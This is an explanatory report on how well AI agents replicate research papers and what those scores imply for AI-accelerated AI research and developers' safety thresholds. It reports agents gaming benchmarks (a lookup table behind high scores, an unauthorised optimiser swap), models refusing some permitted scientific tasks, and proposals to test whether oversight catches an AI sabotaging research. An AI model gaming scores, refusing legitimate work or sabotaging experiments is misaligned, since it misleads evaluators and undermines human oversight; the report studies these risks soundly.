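The simplest way to keep agents from relying on memory is to test them on papers newer than the model. RECLAIM and the PaperRepro tests, for example, use papers from 2025 or later. But such papers don't stay newer than the latest models for long, and a paper's conference date can be misleading because its preprint and code may have appeared months earlier. Outsiders also can't always verify what a model was trained on.

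New papers may differ from old ones in other ways. RFdiffusion3 is newer than ProteinMPNN and showed fewer signs of memorisation, but it is also much more complex, so the agents' poor results on it don't show how they would do on an unfamiliar tool of ordinary difficulty. A better comparison would use many similar papers published in the months just before and after a model's training data ends. A sharp fall in scores at that date would suggest that the agents had relied on memory, since papers in a field rarely become much harder to replicate within a few months.

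A benchmark's makers can also keep the tasks secret. This protects the rubric and the choice of papers, but the papers are usually public, and the model may have trained on them. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the grading. Tools like CMD, whose code has never been public, offer better protection against memorised code, although a model may still have seen the paper or discussions of it.

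Rebuilding a benchmark every year with new papers would limit contamination, but it would take a lot of work if each rubric took several weeks to write, as in PaperBench. Scores from different years would also be hard to compare unless researchers ran some of the older models on the new tasks.

Researchers often retire a benchmark once agents' accuracy approaches the maximum, and move to a harder version. Nadgir and colleagues argue that this puts too much emphasis on accuracy and wastes the chance to study other aspects of performance. They list six, including whether agents succeed through shortcuts. Their argument is a good reason to keep using a saturated benchmark, but it doesn't justify treating the benchmark's scores as evidence of how agents handle new papers.

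Researchers can also alter a familiar task so that remembering the paper helps less. Falck and colleagues did this by changing the dataset or the claim in 20 of Faraday's tasks. Their work also shows that developers now train models to replicate papers. A model trained to replicate a set of papers may do better on them even if it has memorised none of the code, for example because it has learned which experiments are worth running. An outside evaluator who tests a commercial model may not know which papers it was trained to replicate.

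### Removing code and adding hints

AutoExperiment (June 2025) removes up to five functions from a paper's code and has agents rewrite them. An attempt succeeds only if all of the results are correct.

Success falls quickly as the number of missing functions rises, partly because the agent has to write every one correctly. If an agent has an 80% chance of writing each function correctly, and the chances are independent, it will succeed 80% of the time with one function missing, 51% with three and 33% with five, even though its ability and the clarity of the paper stay the same. A steep decline is therefore not evidence that information is missing, because a constant rate of ordinary coding mistakes would also produce one.

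Agents in AutoExperiment did better when they could run and debug their code, and much better when only one of five attempts had to succeed. Both results suggest that ordinary mistakes caused many of the failures. An agent that succeeds on its third attempt had enough information to succeed on its first. But repeated attempts can also help with missing details, because the agent may guess differently each time.

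Adding a description to a fixed task comes closer to isolating the effect of extra detail. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) takes its 19 tasks from a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, as quickly as possible. In each task, the agent receives the training program that held one speed record and has to make the changes that produced the next record. It may also receive a hint describing those changes, in one of three formats that range from pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) to text resembling a research paper.

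The agents struggled to recreate the improvements even with detailed hints. They started with a working program and a description of what to change, so they didn't have to work out the data, the evaluation or most of the settings. This supports the view that engineering was the main obstacle for the models of mid-2025. But a detailed hint can still omit something important, and some of the changes were optimisations for particular hardware, which require unusual engineering skill. Newer models might also make much better use of the same hints.

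### Separating missing details from poor engineering

The speedrunning hints and the full papers in ReproBAIT gave agents more information, but neither experiment also varied how well the agent's code was checked and repaired. A two-by-two design would do both. Researchers would choose papers whose results they had already reproduced with the authors' code, then run the same agent on each paper under four conditions:

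1. The agent works from the paper alone.
2. The agent also gets a list of the choices that affect the result but don't appear in the paper.
3. The agent works from the paper alone, and an expert finds and repairs mistakes in its code.
4. The agent gets both the list and the expert's repairs.

Suppose the success rates were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Without expert debugging | With expert debugging |
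|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 20% | 35% |
| Paper and omitted details | 30% | 60% |

The list of details alone raises the success rate by 10 points, and debugging alone raises it by 15. With both, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, compared with the 45% expected if the two effects simply added up. The extra 15 points are called an interaction, meaning each kind of help is more useful when the agent also has the other.

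To see where the interaction might come from, imagine that the experiment covers 100 papers and that each kind of help never does any harm. The results would fit this breakdown:

| What the agent needs in order to succeed | Papers |
|---|---|
| No help | 20 |
| Only the omitted details | 10 |
| Only debugging | 15 |
| Both | 15 |
| Something else | 40 |

For the 15 papers in the fourth row, the agent lacks a necessary detail and has also made a mistake in its code. Either problem alone would make it fail, so these failures can't be meaningfully divided between the paper and the agent.

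The details' share of the total 40-point gain depends on whether they are counted before or after debugging, even though the results are the same. If the researchers add the details first, the success rate rises from 20% to 30%, and debugging then raises it to 60%, so the details appear to account for 10 of the 40 points, or 25%. If they start with debugging, the rate rises from 20% to 35%, and the details then add 25 points, or about 63% of the gain. Averaging the two orders gives the details about 44%, but averaging is only a convention, and the figure doesn't describe any particular failure.

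The experiment could still show how much authors could help agents by documenting more, and how much developers could gain by improving how agents debug. If one kind of help had almost no effect, that would be strong evidence against the corresponding view for that agent and those papers.

This experiment would be difficult to run well. An expert who changes a learning rate because training looks unstable may be supplying a missing detail as well as repairing the code, so the expert should correct only departures from the paper or from the agent's stated plan. The list of omitted details should contain words and numbers, not code. Agents without the list could receive a note of the same length containing only harmless facts, in case extra text makes an agent work more carefully. The papers would also have to be newer than the model's training data, or agents without the list might remember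 the omitted details.

Compiling the list would take considerable effort, because someone would have to compare each paper with its code and decide which differences matter. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that the best models they tested identified fewer than half of the real discrepancies between papers and code, so experts would probably have to do much of this work.

The experiment would also need to be large. Detecting a 15-point interaction with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 290 attempts in each condition if the attempts were independent. That is nearly 1,200 attempts in total, though using the same papers in all four conditions could reduce the number. At ReproBAIT's average of about $21 per attempt, computing would cost roughly $25,000. Experiments in other papers can cost far more, and paying experts to debug about 580 attempts would probably be the largest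 expense.

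## What replication scores say about AI doing AI research

Safety evaluators measure replication because of two possible dangers. AI systems that can rebuild published research might speed up AI development, perhaps to a pace that people can't oversee. Outsiders might also use an agent to rebuild a dangerous tool whose developers withheld the code. A high replication score is some evidence of either danger, but judging the risk from it takes several more steps.

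### From a score to faster AI development

The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent scores well at replicating machine learning papers.
2. It can therefore do much of the engineering in an AI company's own research.
3. The company's research goes faster.
4. Its models improve faster.
5. The models become dangerous before people have learned to control them or to check the agents' work.

A good score is only moderate evidence that an agent can do a company's engineering. The papers in PaperBench describe finished work that can be replicated on a single machine, while a company's researchers use large clusters and private code, and many of their ideas fail. Most of the score may also be credit for code that nobody ran.

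Even an agent that does the engineering perfectly speeds up only part of the research. Suppose engineering takes a share p of the time in a project, and agents make that share s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If engineering takes half of a project's time and agents do it ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if engineering were instant, the project would go only twice as fast, because people would still spend as long choosing questions, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. The speedup could be larger if faster engineering leads researchers to change how they work and try more ideas.

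Faster research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because experiments share limited computing power and the easiest improvements may run out. Replication tests are furthest from measuring whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work, and whether oversight can keep pace, two questions that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. An agent that replicates papers well could help with either capabilities or safety work.

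A low replication score isn't very reassuring, because an agent can speed up research without being able to replicate a whole paper. It can write the code while a person makes the decisions. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it (METR, 2026).

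### From a score to a rebuilt tool

ReproBAIT, the test in which agents rebuilt biological AI tools, addresses the second danger more directly than PaperBench does. After a high score, an evaluator still has to show that the rebuilt tool works, that an agent could do the same for a tool whose code is secret, and that someone intent on misusing the tool could get the data and an agent willing to help. The tool would also have to give that person an ability they couldn't get from public software, and they would need the laboratory skills to use it.

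Several of these steps are weak. GPT-5.6 Sol earned some of its high scores with a lookup table, which wouldn't help anyone design something new. Agents matched a closed-source tool, but it was an easy one, and they received the training data. A developer who withholds the data as well as the code may be much better protected. Some models also refuse some scientific tasks, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on PaperBenchX.

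Average scores can understate this danger because an attacker needs only one success. If an agent rebuilds a tool in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At ReproBAIT's average cost per attempt, ten attempts would cost about $210. The attacker would still need a way to tell which attempt had worked. To assess this danger, an evaluator should report the best result from many attempts as well as the average.

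### Safety frameworks and system cards

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that describe which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The three best-known frameworks all cover AI research, but none uses a benchmark score as its threshold.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

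OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines its "high" level as a model that gives every OpenAI researcher as much help as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Its "critical" level is fully automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has one level for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Either company may have revised its wording since.

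A replication test can therefore help show that a model is far from a threshold, but it can't show that the model has crossed one. This may be partly why such tests have become less common in system cards. OpenAI had dropped PaperBench from its self-improvement tests by February 2026. Qwen still publishes Code-Dev scores, but it uses them to compare its models with competitors' models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports estimates from Anthropic's recent cards of how much faster its models are improving: at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times in a later Haiku card. *wunan's shortform*, a page on the LessWrong forum, quotes a description of an Anthropic card in which all the tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, so these fixed tests were no longer informative. Heavy users in the same card reported a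 median gain of 2 times from AI and a mean of over 3 times. The discussion includes doubts about those figures, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Fixing a bug, raising a score and recovering a result

If general coding tests predicted replication, evaluators could skip the expensive work of writing rubrics and rerunning experiments. But the tasks differ in what the agent has to do:

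| Task | The agent starts with | Success means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a specified bug | Existing code and a description of the fault | The code passes the tests | SWE-bench |
| Maximising a score | A problem and a scoring rule | A higher score, by any permitted method | MLE-bench, RE-Bench |
| Recovering a prescribed result | A paper | The paper's method gives the paper's result | PaperBench, RECLAIM |

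MLE-bench, which OpenAI researchers released in 2024, consists of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent trains a model, submits its predictions and earns a medal if it would have ranked high enough among the human competitors. METR's RE-Bench, from the same year, has seven research engineering problems, such as making a program run faster. It compares agents with human experts who have the same amount of time.

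With two hours per problem, the best agents in the original RE-Bench study scored about four times as high as the human experts. The experts narrowly overtook them at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32 hours. On PaperBench in 2025, o1 likewise led the human researchers at first and then stopped improving. These agents were much weaker than today's, but the similar results suggest that scores on both tests depend partly on whether an agent can make use of extra time.

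In a score-maximising task, the agent can try many methods and keep whichever works best. An agent that does this when replicating a paper may match the reported result without reproducing the method behind it. In RECLAIM, Muse Spark switched to a standard optimiser, which would have been sensible in a Kaggle competition, but the auditor disqualified the run.

### FrontierCS 2

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines features of all three tasks. Agents try to outperform code that was deleted from published projects. Its 48 tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, including machine learning, databases and robotics. They come from slightly fewer than 48 papers, because a few share a source and one is an original code-breaking challenge.

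One task is based on SVG-EAR, a method for generating videos faster. It computes some blocks of attention, an operation that relates different parts of the video, and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues removed the attention class and three of its functions. The rest of the program still calls the missing functions, so the agent knows where its code must go. To pass, the agent's version must run in at most 96% of the original's time and keep three measures of image quality within narrow limits.

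The agent can submit changes at any time. After each submission, it gets a score on a development set of examples, but it never sees the original authors' score. It chooses one version as final, and a judge tests that version on further examples.

Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, all of which failed the same 16 tasks. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so the 58% pass rate of the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, has a standard error of about 7 points. At the lowest costs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led instead, though its lead depends on how Mang and colleagues priced its tokens.

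The passing rule is strict, because an attempt fails if it misses the threshold on even one measure or example. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip and, on average, closer to the output of full attention, but it failed because the image quality fell too far on two clips. Most attempts that scored higher overall than the original code failed for a similar reason.

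The rule also misses some of what a researcher would value. One task concerns QuarterPIR, which lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which entry it was. In the original version, each reply contains a value for every group of entries, but the user needs only one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, a technique disk arrays use to recover from two failures at once. According to Faisal, this made each lookup 27% smaller. Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the code, because a pass counts the same whether the saving is large or small.

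FrontierCS 2 is closer to original research than replication is, because the agent has to find an improvement. But Mang and colleagues had already chosen the problem, the part of the program to change and the measure of success. Researchers often find those choices harder than the programming.

### Whether coding skill predicts replication

Four models have scores on both FrontierCS 2 and a demanding test of ordinary software work, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its tasks come from open-source projects, and its rubrics reflect what the projects' maintainers would accept. The FrontierCS 2 figures here are from the December leaderboard, as Faisal reports it:

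| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCS 2 tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 26 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 11 or fewer |

The rank correlation is 0.8, but four models in random order would agree at least this well one time in six. The exception is Gemini 4 Argon, which did much worse than GPT-6 Astra on ordinary coding but slightly better on FrontierCS 2. Argon's lead on FrontierCS 2 is uncertain, because in October Mang and colleagues ranked GPT-6 Astra second and found that every agent except Opus 5.5 passed fewer than half the tasks. Faisal doesn't explain why Argon's result is higher in December.

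FrontierCS 2 isn't strictly a replication test. For replication itself, three models have scores on both PaperBench Code-Dev and PaperBenchX:

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev | PaperBenchX partial score | PaperBenchX full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | 46.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | 58.0% | 11.8% |

The three models rank in the opposite order on Code-Dev and PaperBenchX. With only three models, a full reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The Code-Dev scores are also within about four points of one another. PaperBenchX covers mostly other sciences, so knowledge of physics or chemistry could explain the reversal. PaperBenchX also counts Opus 5's scores on the tasks that Fable 5 refused.

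A model that can't write working programs will fail at replication, but among the best models, a coding score seems to be a poor guide to which one replicates best. A model's coding rank also depends on the test used. SWE-2 came third of six models on an earlier version of FrontierCode, with 50.0%, and last of the same six on version 2.0, with 23.9%.

A proper study would run many models on a coding test and on machine learning replications scored only on recovered results. It would need about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores. Models from the same developer tend to resemble one another, so the real number would be higher.

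### The case for replication as an early warning

Replication is a routine part of research. To show that a new training method is better than an old one, researchers have to get the old one working, run both under the same conditions and notice when a baseline looks wrong. An agent that can't do this reliably would struggle to do research without supervision. On this reading, a rising replication score is a sign that AI systems are acquiring a skill they need to do research alone.

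An evaluator can also run a replication test before a company starts using a model, and outsiders can run it on any public model without seeing the company's internal data. In its review of the February risk report, METR asked Anthropic for more forward-looking evidence like this.

But an early warning is useful only if people know which score should worry them, and nobody has shown that a particular replication score precedes a particular speed-up. The choice of score matters a lot. Code-Dev scores rose from 43% in 2025 to 93% in August 2026, which would have looked like a warning. But the best agent's full-reproduction rate on PaperBenchX was only 14% in 2026, when AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. Anyone waiting for that rate to reach 50% might have had no warning, although the benchmark's mix of sciences makes it a poor gauge of AI research specifically.

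### The case that direct measures have overtaken it

A replication task gives the agent the question, the method and usually the answer. A researcher doing original work starts with none of these, and much of the skill lies in choosing promising questions and dropping ideas that aren't working. Lazar, Newman and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations built on narrow, verifiable tasks leave out open-ended research. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to peer review, but they consider reviewers overstretched and their verdicts noisy. Instead, they had researchers grade agents that worked on the questions from the researchers' own unpublished papers.

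Better tests may not solve the problem for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The other option is to measure what happens inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and outside groups track how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes to capital such as computing instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the work.

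Some available measures are crude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that the increase implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

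Surveys and experiments have their own problems. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. It asked about value separately from speed because people may use AI for extra tasks that were barely worth doing. METR (2026) also timed open-source developers with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result clearly differed from zero. The true gain could be much larger, because the later study often missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

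The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

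METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and the causes simply add up, AI contributed 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

Most of the numerical evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

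This "direct" measure therefore shares some weaknesses with a replication score. It shows how fast models are improving at tasks with clear answers, and it depends on which tasks are in the index. METR also drew on other internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can't check how strongly that evidence supports the conclusion, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

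The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's threshold is also a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Using a private version of the report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

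Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, also thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company had said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had done so, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Another drawback of direct measures is that they show acceleration only after a company has started using the models that cause it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues as lagging proxies and raises the question of what values would indicate too much risk. Anthropic has reported some similar figures, such as productivity and its ability to oversee agents, without setting levels at which it would limit the agents' use.

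Replication scores and rates of progress don't measure whether people would notice an agent sabotaging an experiment. Chan and colleagues propose testing that separately by directing an AI system to subvert the research process and checking whether the company's ordinary oversight catches it.
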